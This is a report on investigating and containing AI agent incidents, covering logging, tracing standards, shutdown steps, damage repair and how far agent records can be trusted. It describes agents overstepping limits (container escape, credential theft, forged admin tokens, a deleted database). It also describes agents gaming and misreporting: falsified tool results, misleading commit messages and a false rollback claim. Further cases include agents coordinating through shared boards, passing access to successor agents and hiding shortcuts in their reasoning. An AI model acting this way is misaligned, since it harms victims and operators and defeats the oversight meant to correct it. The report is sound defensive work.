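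Continuous recording reduces what the responder has to capture by hand. The log contains the agent's context, its tool calls and their results, and the pages it read. A version history can record the system prompt and permissions, which change only when somebody edits them. The responder still has to copy the running processes, temporary files, queued jobs and memory by hand, but a five-minute delay may be acceptable for most of these if the container still exists.

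METR's inquiry had to work with incomplete records. The agents' transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the times themselves and checked their estimates against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. A timestamp would have added a few bytes to each step. Most of the transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, partly because container resets had wiped the most recent steps. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Before then, agents had already had the access they needed to alter it.

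### What developers and deployers should retain

Ezell and colleagues give the most complete published account of what to keep. They address it to the developers who build agents and the deployers who put them to use, because outsiders usually have no access to the records. They group the information into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools.

An activity log records everything that goes into and comes out of each component. For the model, that means the prompts, outside material such as web pages, the chain of thought, the planned actions and the final output. For the scaffold, it means the original request, the calls the scaffold made, the results and the decisions of any filters. If a second model checks the first one's work, the log should also include the checker's inputs and outputs. Ezell and colleagues want complete records by default, with timestamps,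 anonymised user and session identifiers, location data and a label for the component that produced each entry.

System documentation covers how developers built and trained the system, which version was running, and what changed between versions in the training data, learning methods or scaffold code. The system's settings help investigators rerun an incident. These include the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the random seed, a number that fixes the starting point for those choices. "Access" means a secure way for investigators to use the system itself when documents are not enough.

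Information about tools is the easiest to overlook because much of it never passes through the agent. Ezell and colleagues list the actions the agent tried, the data and errors the tool returned, the agent's instructions for using it, and whether the agent got access with the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account it created itself. They also want the state of the tool before, during and after the agent used it. Their example is a shopping cart, but the same would apply to a database volume that also held its own backups, as at PocketOS. An activity log there would show the deletion request, but to explain why that request also removed the backups, investigators would need a record of how the storage was set up and the provider's documentation as it stood that day. Ezell and colleagues suggest linking to archived copies of public pages, which would preserve such documentation.

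EchoLeak, an example from Ezell and colleagues, shows how missing records can leave the cause of a failure unclear. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let hidden instructions in an email make the assistant reveal private data. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for a real user's request, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Those faults need different fixes. To tell them apart, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and its output.

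Some of this material should be left out of an incident report that other people will read. Ezell and colleagues recommend that the report include redacted logs and basic facts about versions and tools, with the full records held back for investigators who ask. Trout and colleagues reach a similar list from the insurer's side, because without logs a claims adjuster has little to go on except the account of the customer, who has a financial interest in the claim.

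### Tracing standards

Companies can keep these records in the common formats that OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets for monitoring software. Its basic record is the trace, which breaks a job into timed entries called spans. In its conventions for generative AI, one span can cover an agent's whole run, while others cover each model call and tool use. These conventions are meant to let an investigator follow a run across products from several companies without translating each one's field names.

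OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes many of the fields an investigator would want: the agent's identifier and version, the conversation it belonged to, the temperature, the seed, the model the software requested, and the model that answered. The agent identifier would have helped with a shared credential like the one OpenAI gave its agents, because it can distinguish agents that log in with the same key.

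OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells toolmakers not to record instructions, inputs or outputs by default. Recording a tool call's arguments, its result and any retrieved documents is also optional. OpenTelemetry's reasons are storage costs, regulation and the need to control who can read user data. These are good reasons for everyday monitoring, but a default trace has little forensic value. In a case like PocketOS, it might show when the agent used a tool and that the call raised no error, but not what the call deleted.

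Even with the optional fields switched on, a trace can lack the text the agent read, because the format requires only an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document. Tools may also cut long messages short, and the monitoring system that receives them may have a size limit. For live products, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in separate storage, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the trace, which is also the best option for forensics. Many companies keep only a sample of their traces to save money, but OpenTelemetry advises toolmakers to pass the content on for upload even when the trace is not in the sample. OpenTelemetry has not yet defined a common method for recording the references.

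OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are also still changing. The project labels them "Development", meaning they are not yet stable. A notice on the old page, *Moved*, directs readers to a separate repository. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the move took place in June 2026 and that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. Fngi (2026), a security practitioner, still described the conventions as unstable in a post of 8 October, *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*.

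Investigators can miss evidence when a new version of the conventions renames a field. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes in each version, including one that renamed the field for the model's provider. Fngi warns that a dashboard that filters on an old field name may leave out part of the data without reporting an error. An investigator who searches six months of logs for one provider's models could miss records in the same way and wrongly conclude that an agent was inactive. Storing the version of the conventions with each trace prevents this and takes almost no extra storage.

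In-house tools may produce no spans unless their developers add the recording code. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that adding this code for each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time, and that the project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code. A company can check the recording with little effort by having an agent do something harmless and distinctive, then trying to reconstruct what it did from the trace alone.

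### What model providers do not hand over

Most companies rent their models over the internet, so some of the evidence is on the provider's computers. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced traces from its hosted agents, API and SDKs. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that the feature began as a public beta. The traces make the customer's side of the record easier to collect, but a trace in a standard format does not give the customer everything the provider has.

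The main gap in the record is usually the model's raw chain of thought. Ezell and colleagues list it among the information that developers and deployers may have but others lack, and Wang notes that OpenTelemetry's agent spans do not expose a model's private reasoning. Providers have a commercial reason to withhold it. In METR's inquiry, the investigators read about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning intact, but OpenAI limited the published report to thirty raw excerpts to protect its intellectual property. The loss is serious for a customer, because the reasoning bears on every category of cause in Ezell and colleagues' framework. Some providers offer a summary of the reasoning, which is worth saving but may omit relevant details.

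Each model response normally comes with an identifier, and OpenTelemetry has a field for it. If a customer keeps these identifiers and reports the incident before the model's provider deletes its logs, the provider can look up exactly what the model wrote.

Customers also cannot count on a fixed version of the model. The name in a request may be a general label that the provider assigns to different versions over time. In OpenTelemetry's own examples, a request for "gpt-4" gets an answer from "gpt-4-0613", and only the longer name identifies the version that acted. Providers can also remove settings. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* announced on 30 October 2026 that it would remove the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 November, after which requests for it would return an error. A team that began rerunning an October incident in December would have to use a different mode or a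 newer model, so it could not be sure that a difference in behaviour came from the repair it was testing.

### Keeping the model runnable

A complete transcript shows what an agent did on one occasion. Investigators need to run the model to find out whether it would do the same again, or whether one message made the difference. Trout and colleagues describe a simple use for this in insurance claims, where an adjuster sends the recorded prompts to the model without the company's scaffold. If the fault still appears, the model is the more likely source. They expect few claims to be large enough to justify the work, but want the option to be available.

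After the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators could not query the model behind most of the agents involved. METR attributes about 95% of the agents to an internal OpenAI research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI said of the research model that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and told the investigators that its own researchers could not query it either. The investigators had a great deal of text about why agents joined the attack, but they could not test those explanations on the model that had produced most of it.

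OpenAI had good reasons to encrypt the model. Responders did not yet know everything the agents had reached, and a copy left available for research might have caused more damage or been obtained by people who would misuse it. Encryption also preserves the model as long as OpenAI keeps the keys, whereas deletion would have been irreversible.

These reasons are strongest in the first days and do not justify banning all access for the whole investigation. The model cannot act without a scaffold, so investigators could give it a recorded context on an isolated machine, ask for the next step a hundred times and never run any of the calls it wrote. Some risk would remain, because the machine would hold a dangerous model and people would read its output, but it would be far lower than the risk of running the original evaluation again. Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators on-site access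 or a purpose-built interface, and METR's team was already working on OpenAI's premises for six days between late July and mid-August. OpenAI was right to shut the model down, but it could have prepared a restricted way to query it while the outside inquiry was under way.

To keep a model runnable, the developer has to store its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the software that ran it, its settings and the scaffold, because Ezell and colleagues specify the same version in the same runtime environment as in the incident. A customer who rents a model can only ask the provider to keep these, preferably in a contract signed before an incident.

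### The price of keeping everything

The text of an agent's run takes little space if a company stores it only once. If an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the run comes to 200,000 tokens, or about 0.8 megabytes at four bytes per token. But the scaffold sends the accumulated context to the model again at every step, so a log that saves each input in full will contain the first step 200 times. That log comes to 20.1 million tokens, or about 80 megabytes. At 10,000 runs a day, the company would store about 800 gigabytes daily instead of 8.

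OpenTelemetry's input field holds the chat history sent to the model, so a company that records it for every call can store the same text many times. This repetition can also raise the bill when a provider charges by volume. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Traces Turns the Proxy Layer into OpenTelemetry Spans* (2026) reports that, from 1 December 2026, Cloudflare would charge for its general web traces by the volume it takes in and retains. Saving each new piece of text once, with a list of the pieces that made up each input, keeps the evidence complete at a fraction of the size. Screenshots and disk copies take up much more room, and a company may reasonably keep them only for risky work.

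Reading the records can cost more than storing them. METR estimates that its team used about $400,000 worth of credits, which OpenAI provided free, to have AI models analyse the transcripts and the message board. Recording identifiers and times properly can reduce this cost, since searching by agent and minute is much cheaper than having a model read everything.

Privacy is a harder problem than storage. OpenTelemetry warns that inputs and outputs are likely to contain personal data. They can also contain passwords and keys, because any secret an agent reads enters its context. A full log of the runs in which OpenAI's agents read stored secrets would be valuable to an intruder. Companies can reduce this risk by recording an identifier for each credential instead of its value, removing known secrets from the ordinary log, and limiting access to the unredacted log. After an incident, they should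 assume that every secret in the transcript needs replacing.

Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a fixed initial period, and longer if they are needed for an investigation. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements under which the provider stores nothing by default, so those customers have no logs unless they keep their own.

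Keeping logs for 30 days is enough when an agent deletes a database, because somebody will notice within hours. It would have been too short for OpenAI. The agents' first message board began on 12 May, so a 30-day limit would have started to erase its records on 11 June, more than two weeks before the port sweep raised an alert. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, for example when an agent can make purchases or influence financial decisions. The same reasoning applies to an agent with credentials for a live database. For other agents, a company could delete the content after a month and keep the times, identifiers, versions and tool names for a year. This would protect most of the private material and still let investigators establish which agent did what. Legal duties to preserve evidence may override either limit.

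### A minimum capture list

If the agent is still causing harm, the responder should cut off its tools before copying anything. After that, the responder should work down this list, noting who made each copy and when:

1. Suspend the session and its container without deleting either. Export the full context, any summaries and the text they replaced.
2. Copy the container's memory, running processes, network connections and temporary files.
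3. List all queued jobs, scheduled tasks and sub-agents, including any on other machines.
4. Check that the log contains the tool results and retrieved pages. If a page is missing, fetch it again at once and label it as a later copy.
5. Copy the memory stores before another run loads or changes them.
6. Record which credentials the agent used and what they permitted, and export the logs of every system that accepted them.
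7. Save the system prompt, tool descriptions, permission settings and exact scaffold version.
8. Save the name of the model that answered, its settings and the response identifiers, then ask the provider in writing to preserve its own logs and keep that version runnable.

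## Stopping the agent and undoing the damage

Ending an agent's session stops only one process. By then the agent may have started other agents, queued jobs, copied passwords and left files where a later run will find them. No single step deals with all of these, so containment takes several.

### The containment sequence

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves running | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
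| Pause or kill the agent's process | New tool calls | Requests that other systems have already accepted; programs on other machines | Pause: open connections. Kill: memory, temporary files and perhaps the context |
| Revoke credentials and sessions | New requests with those credentials | Other credentials the agent has copied; some tokens until they expire | Account records, if someone deletes the account instead of disabling it |
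| Cut network routes | Data leaving and commands arriving | Local commands; traffic through any service still on the permitted list | Live connections and remote sessions |
| Stop sub-agents and scheduled jobs | Work that would outlast the agent | Jobs on machines nobody has listed | The contents of the queue |
| Freeze shared stores | Agents passing information to each other | Copies elsewhere; anything agents have already read | Everything in the store, if someone wipes it |

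Responders first have to stop the agent from outside it. Securight's *Incident Response for Agents*, an online guide, warns against sending corrective prompts to a compromised agent, since an agent following injected instructions may ignore or misuse those prompts. The warning also makes sense when there is no attacker, because a message telling the agent to stop is just more text in its context, and the model may still write another tool call.

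The switch also has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a container and took control of the machine running it, where they might have been able to reverse a pause. When that happens, responders have to work from a higher level, such as the cloud provider's controls, and use an emergency account whose password is not in any store the agents have read.

Tokens an agent already holds may keep working after responders disable its account, because many services accept any unexpired token with a valid signature without checking whether it has been revoked. Anyone who steals the signing key can also make new tokens. OpenAI's agents stole such a key from the internal package server on 13 July and used it to give themselves administrator rights. After such a theft, responders have to replace the key, which also logs out legitimate users.

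Short credential lifetimes limit this problem. The Australian Signals Directorate's November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. By contrast, OpenAI found that on 9 July its agents had obtained one-year access tokens from the package server.

Responders who cut off an agent's network access have to block indirect routes too, such as the package server that OpenAI's agents used. On 20 July, OpenAI at first blocked all outbound traffic from the affected environment. It also deleted the private links to its web cache, blocked access to the package server, and then removed that server from the environment.

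A victim has fewer ways to stop an agent than its operator does. Hugging Face could not pause agents running at OpenAI, but it could disconnect its own systems. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last agent action on Hugging Face's systems was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. OpenAI's evaluations ran for six more days.

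Code that an agent has placed on other systems may keep running after the agent stops. On Hugging Face's servers, the agents had installed a script that checked for new commands every five seconds. In the AISI incident, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the agents' code ran inside a GitHub user's container and inside Dependabot, a GitHub service that updates software components. AISI could not have stopped that code by shutting down its own machines.

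Responders should block new launches before they kill any running agents. Container management software often restarts containers that die, so killing an agent may just start a new copy. Securight recommends disabling the agent's entry in the system that authorises it and temporarily freezing the permissions of other agents that share its credentials. OpenAI did not fully block new ExploitGym launches until the day after it began stopping the runs.

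Freezing a shared store has to block agents from both reading and writing to it. A read-only message board would still let a new agent read everything the earlier ones had posted. Investigators should get a copy of the store before anyone wipes it.

These steps work best when taken at the same time, because an agent that finds one route closed may look for another, as one of OpenAI's agents did on 9 July. If responders do not yet know which runs are dangerous, they can also disable the model for everyone, which stops unidentified agents but also stops legitimate work. AISI did this, although the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that it did so later in the day, after ending the tests and quarantining the machines.

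### Pausing, isolating or killing

Pausing the agent freezes its processes but keeps them in memory, so investigators can examine them and the operator can resume them after a false alarm. On a machine the operator controls, pausing a container takes about as long as killing it, so the operator rarely has a reason to kill it first.

A paused program may hold database locks that make other users' requests wait. Killing the program drops its connection, and the database normally cancels the unfinished change. A responder who pauses an agent on a live system should therefore expect to copy what is needed and end the process within minutes.

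Isolation means cutting the agent off while it continues to run. It suits a machine that cannot be shut down because it also serves customers, but it preserves evidence poorly. The agent keeps changing local files and adding to its context, and the scaffold may replace the harmful steps in that context with a summary. The agent also has time to look for a way around the isolation.

The choice is harder when a product offers only a cancel button that closes the session and discards the context. Suppose an agent is wrongly changing 50 customer records a second. Cancelling takes two seconds, exporting the context and then cancelling takes 30, and revoking the credential would take even longer. Exporting first means the agent damages 1,400 more records. If a tested backup holds all of them, restoring 1,500 records is little harder than restoring 100, and the context is probably worth the wait.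 If the agent is instead sending customers 50 emails a second, nobody can recall the extra 1,400 emails, and the responder should cancel at once.

Responders should use the fastest stop available when harm is ongoing and irreversible, even if that destroys evidence. When the harm is slow or reversible, they should pause the agent, copy the evidence and then kill the process. If they don't know what kind of harm it is, they should treat it as irreversible until someone has checked.

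The one exception to stopping an agent immediately is when stopping could itself cause damage. For example, an agent halfway through moving customer accounts between two databases might leave both unusable if it stops there. It may be safer to take away only the tool causing harm and have someone watch the agent until the move reaches a point from which staff can continue.

Reversibility matters for automatic shutdown too. ASD's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* recommends that automated responses be pre-approved, narrowly scoped and reversible. ASD wrote this for companies defending internet-facing services, but it also applies well to OpenAI's plan to end evaluations when nobody answers a page. By that standard, the automatic action should be a pause rather than a kill, so that a false alarm does little more than delay the evaluation.

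### What later agents pick up

On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation run regained administrator access at OpenAI. They ran on a different model from the two behind the Hugging Face attack. The earlier activity had left key material and token-forging code in a part of the package server's cache that anyone could read without logging in. The agents found these, decrypted the signing key and made a new administrator token. OpenAI notes that they did not need to keep a hidden program running on the server, because they could generate new credentials at any time.

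The second model needed only a similar task and access to the same files, so ending the original runs or locking down the original model would not have prevented this.

At AISI, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. According to AISI, it also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Because this material was on a public site, AISI needed GitHub's help to remove it.

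Agents at OpenAI also deliberately passed on unfinished work. METR describes how a new agent reached the main July message board about ten hours after the board began and had the same task as the agent that founded it. The older agent gave the new one a dossier of research on cheating the test and made it its designated successor. The new agent went on to assign work to hundreds of others. More agents joined as OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. About 1,200 agents used the board in all, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, so shutting down the agent that founded it would have made little difference after the first day.

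### OpenAI's clean-up

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six pods (groups of containers that run together) and removed 22 administrator accounts, all created by models. They also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI's published timeline records the creation of only three such administrator accounts, two of them before the server's rebuild in early July. A responder who searched only for accounts linked to known events would have missed most of the 22, so the search has to start from a full list of accounts on the system.

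OpenAI also reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised, and started a full rebuild of the affected cluster, its database and its storage. Its report of 26 August did not give a completion date. A full rebuild is expensive, but if responders remove only what they have found, anything they missed stays in the system.

A rebuild can bring the problem back. From 9 July, agents tried to replace a trusted container image (the template from which new containers start) in the package server's cache with one they controlled, and they succeeded in changing the cache. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the false image, but its systems could have fetched and run it automatically when they created or restarted the right kind of container. Responders should rebuild from copies that the agents could not have changed.

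Shutting down the models took longer than shutting down the machines. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported that every workload using the family of research models was off, and the company had locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model at issue and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which it describes as low-traffic. A register of every stored copy would include a rarely used checkpoint, which a shutdown list based on recent activity could easily miss.

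Hugging Face, the victim, closed the path the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution, which was sensible because a log may record that an agent read a file but not what the agent copied from it.

A first search often misses incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which the company found three cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to real systems. The AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged, and found nothing else as serious. After a first search, a team should at least check whether its list of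 places to search was complete.

### Which actions people can undo

Once the agent has stopped, responders can sort its actions by the best remedy available.

| Remedy | Example | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Restore | Recover a deleted database from a separate backup | Work done since the backup |
| Compensate | Refund a payment the agent made by mistake | Fees, delay and anything the customer did in the meantime |
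| Notify | Tell people that an agent has their passwords, so they can change them | Any use of the passwords before then |
| None | An agent copies private source code, or a person reads a deceptive message | The disclosure or the deception itself |

The same action can change category over time. ASD (2026) discussed a news report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes too far ahead. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and it could not reverse the removal. The gym's staff could presumably have put the customer back if they had noticed before the class. After the class, they could only have apologised or offered another place.

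A backup is a remedy only if the agent cannot destroy it. ASD asks for backups that are recent, tested and protected from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. PocketOS's backups lacked that protection.

Restoring a backup also removes legitimate work. Suppose the last backup dates from 12:00, an agent damages the database at 12:50 and someone notices at 14:50. Restoring the 12:00 backup discards 50 minutes of legitimate work from before the damage and two hours from after it. A database that logs every change can usually rebuild its state at 12:49, which saves most of the first 50 minutes. To save the two hours as well, staff have to reverse only the agent's changes, and other people may have built on those. If the agent halved a price and customers then placed orders, resetting the price doesn't correct those orders.

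Researchers have tried designing agents that can undo their own changes. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud services under a rule called transactional no-regression. The agents group their changes, check the state of the service, and reverse the whole group if the service is worse off. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. This suggests that undo can make an agent more useful as well as safer, since the agent can try a repair and reverse it if it makes things worse.

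The rule depends on being able to reverse each change reliably, and on the software detecting when things have got worse. Cloud settings often meet both conditions, but a sent email meets neither. A developer can apply the same idea outside cloud repair by sorting tools in advance by whether their effects can be reversed. The agent would use reversible tools freely, while the scaffold would delay irreversible calls or hold them until a person approved them. For example, a deletion that takes effect after 24 hours gives staff a day to cancel it.

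### Before the agent runs again

Agents were back on the internet within a day of OpenAI's restart on 7 July, although some early evidence had looked good. At 12:56 UTC on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. The first success came 35 hours later by another route. The failed attempts showed that the old request no longer worked, but they could not rule out a persistent agent finding another way.

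Before restarting the agent, the team should identify the cause of the incident, or at least remove the access that made the harm possible. It should also replace every credential the agent could have read and account for every job, account and shared file. The team should then test the containment by having someone try to escape it, preferably using an agent at least as capable as the one in the incident. The test should cover the route used in the incident and also give the agent time to search for new ones.

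Better instructions help, but they are not enough alone. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that using the scaffold and system prompt of Codex, its coding product, could cut its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure to less than 1% of the earlier rate. If 1% of the 700 agents in the attack had still acted that way, seven would have, and a single agent can leave a working key for the rest. ASD cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

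Someone also has to be able to stop the agent next time. ASD recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures and making sure operators can isolate systems or halt a test. OpenAI is building tools that would let responders halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. A team can rehearse a shutdown with little effort by starting a few harmless agents with sub-agents and scheduled jobs, triggering the shutdown, and counting how many are still running ten minutes later.

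AISI was more cautious than OpenAI had been in early July. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to tighten control of internet access, monitor each run as it happens, and review how it designs the tests before resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October, about nine weeks after the incident, that the changes were in place and most evaluation work could resume. Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The test redesign includes checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route, which removes one reason for them to try a different route.

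OpenAI's approach after 20 July was also stricter. It now decides on each workload separately, with conditions on the environment, network, prompts, monitoring and review. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber evaluations to restart. For companies using agents in ordinary work, ASD (2026) advises increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature. A coding agent that has deleted a database might first get read-only access, then permission to write to a test copy, and access to live data only after staff have restored that copy from a backup at least once.

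## Whether the records can be trusted

Investigators depend on saved records to explain an agent's actions, and the agent itself wrote or relayed much of what those records contain. They have to check separately whether the record is complete, whether anyone has altered it, whether it was true when it was recorded, and whether the agent's own account explains what it did. A complete, unaltered log can still contain a false tool result, and an accurate list of actions may not show why the agent took them.

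### How much is missing

In their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research compared a copy of the agents' main message board with about 1,300 transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from those sent between 7 and 13 July, excluding files, and searched the transcripts for the step in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because most transcripts had small gaps, partly from container resets, and an unknown number stopped early.

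A sample of 100 messages leaves a fair amount of uncertainty. If investigators estimate a share p from n random messages, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the true share usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. If they found 92 of the 100 messages, the standard error would be 2.7 percentage points, and the true share could plausibly be between about 87% and 97%. Narrowing that range to one point either way would take nearly 3,000 messages.

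The estimate for the agents is also less precise than it appears. Even if all 100 messages had been traced to agents in the dataset, a true share as low as 97% would be barely plausible, since it would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.97^100). If three messages had not been traced to those agents, the true share could plausibly be as low as about 92%. "Well over 95%" therefore requires either a nearly perfect result or support from other evidence.

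If an account of the attack depends on ten particular steps, a capture rate of 92% gives only a 43% chance that all ten are on record, assuming the gaps fall at random. In practice, the losses cluster just before a disruption, because a reset removes the most recent steps, and something important may have happened then.

The test also sampled messages from OpenAI's copy of the message board, so it would have missed any that an agent deleted before OpenAI made the copy. METR found agents trying to edit or delete messages but saw none succeed, and considered it unlikely that they had materially changed the copy. However, METR had no transcripts of the 19 July break-in at OpenAI, when agents had administrator access. Some communication also never passed through the board. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the package server, which METR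 found plausible but did not check carefully. Agents also exchanged files through outside services.

The way transcripts are selected can also bias the findings. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search tends to find agents that took part and miss those that read the board and did something else. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for contact with the main board, and METR significantly expanded and revised its report.

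A company investigating an ordinary accident can run the same kind of test with little effort. It can pick 100 changes from the database's own log and look for each in the agent's transcript, then pick 100 tool calls from the transcript and look for each in the log. A change with no matching call suggests that the transcript is missing a step or that another user made the change. A call with no matching change suggests that the tool failed or that its recorded result is false.

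### Showing that nobody has edited the log

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, called a hash, and even a small change to the text almost always gives a different code. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the new log entry, h_(i-1) is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two end to end, and H is the hash function. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0.

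In a toy version small enough to check by hand, each entry is a two-digit code, and H joins the old hash to the entry and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The starting value is 00. An agent opens a database (41), deletes the orders table (17) and reports that it has finished (58). Later, someone changes the deletion entry to a harmless read (18).

| Entry | Original calculation | After the edit |
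|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the database | 0041 → 41 | 0041 → 41 |
| 2. Delete the orders table, changed to "read" | 4117 → 43 | 4118 → 44 |
| 3. Report that the task is finished | 4358 → 90 | 4458 → 93 |

The final hash is now 93, so anyone who kept the original 90 can tell that the log has changed. A two-digit hash would be useless in practice, because roughly one edit in 97 would produce the same hash by chance. Real hash functions such as SHA-256, which has a 256-bit output, are designed to make finding a match impractical.

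The check works only if the original hash is somewhere the forger can't reach. Someone who controls the entire log can edit the second entry, recompute every later hash and leave a chain with no visible fault. They can also cut off the end, since the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves. The logging system should immediately send each new hash and its entry number to a separate machine that the agent cannot write to. Signing the hashes helps only while the private key stays secret, and OpenAI's agents stole a signing key from the package server.

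Some agents in the Hugging Face attack noticed that they could edit or delete log files inside their own containers, and correctly concluded that those files were not the authoritative record. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that companies should treat the systems that record and display an agent's output as security-critical, and the output itself as untrusted input. Even with an intact log, investigators can reach the wrong conclusion if a viewer leaves out part of a long tool result, or if an AI model reviewing a transcript follows instructions in it.

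A hash chain can't reveal events that nobody recorded. If the scaffold didn't log a step, the chain links the entries before and after it without a gap. The chain also doesn't test whether an entry is true. If a tool reported that it had saved a backup when it hadn't, the chain would preserve the false report.

### Entries that were false from the start

METR found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its dataset, contained tool results that agents had altered. It saw no agent successfully edit a transcript afterwards, so a hash chain would probably not have flagged these 96. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests. METR looked for subtler ones and found none, but it could not rule them out, and its automated search had missed some cases the investigators knew about.

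The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. In the cases METR saw, they reasoned about fooling the scorer, not people. This motive is less sinister than wanting to deceive investigators, but a false tool result can mislead an investigator whatever the agent's purpose. The agents' behavior also suggests that developers should be careful about scoring agents on their transcripts, because this can give agents a reason to falsify them.

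Agents write other records too, such as status reports and descriptions of code changes. One agent in the attack used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, and gave the change an inaccurate, harmless-sounding description. An investigator who read only the list of changes could easily have missed it.

The best check on a doubtful entry is a record from a system the agent did not control, such as a log from the cloud provider or the network equipment. A dashboard that gets its data from the scaffold is not an independent check, because it will repeat the scaffold's errors. Clocks also need checking, which is why Brezinski and Killalea advise investigators to note how far each machine's clock is from standard time. In a nine-second incident, a database clock running ten seconds slow could make a deletion appear to come before the request that caused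 it.

### Why a confession is weak evidence

When people ask an agent after an accident why it acted as it did, it may respond with a fluent apology. The model writes that apology after the fact and keeps no separate record of its earlier motives. If the session is still open, it can read what it did and infer a motive, much as an outside reader would. If the scaffold has dropped the earlier reasoning to save space, the model has to infer the motive from the actions alone. Models may have some ability to report on their own processing, but an investigator can't tell from an apology whether the model used that ability.

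The wording of a question also affects the agent's answer. "Why did you ignore the instruction not to touch production?" assumes that the instruction was in the agent's context and that the agent understood it. A model trained to be agreeable may accept both assumptions and apologise for defying an instruction that was lost hours earlier when its context was summarised. Investigators who relied on that apology would then try to fix the model when the fault was in the scaffold.

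Investigators can test how reliable a model's confession is by giving the same model the transcript of an accident with a known innocent cause, such as a misleading tool description, and asking the same accusing question. If it confesses to breaking the rules there too, its confession in the real case is nearly worthless as evidence. They can also ask it a neutral question 20 times, each time from the same saved context, and check whether its explanations agree. If it gives 20 different motives, investigators have good reason to ignore all of them, though agreement would not prove the explanation true.

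Factual statements from an agent need checking as well. In 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit wrongly told a user that a deleted database could not be rolled back. An agent's answer can still be a useful lead if it names a file or account that investigators can look up. They should copy the agent's context before asking it anything, because the question and answer become part of that context.

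### How far to believe the chain of thought

The chain of thought is better evidence than an apology because the model wrote it before acting, and it was part of the input that led to the action. It may still leave out what mattered. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes reading a model's reasoning as a promising but imperfect way to catch misbehaviour, and warns that it may be fragile.

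Google has since published an example of how training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while mentions of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

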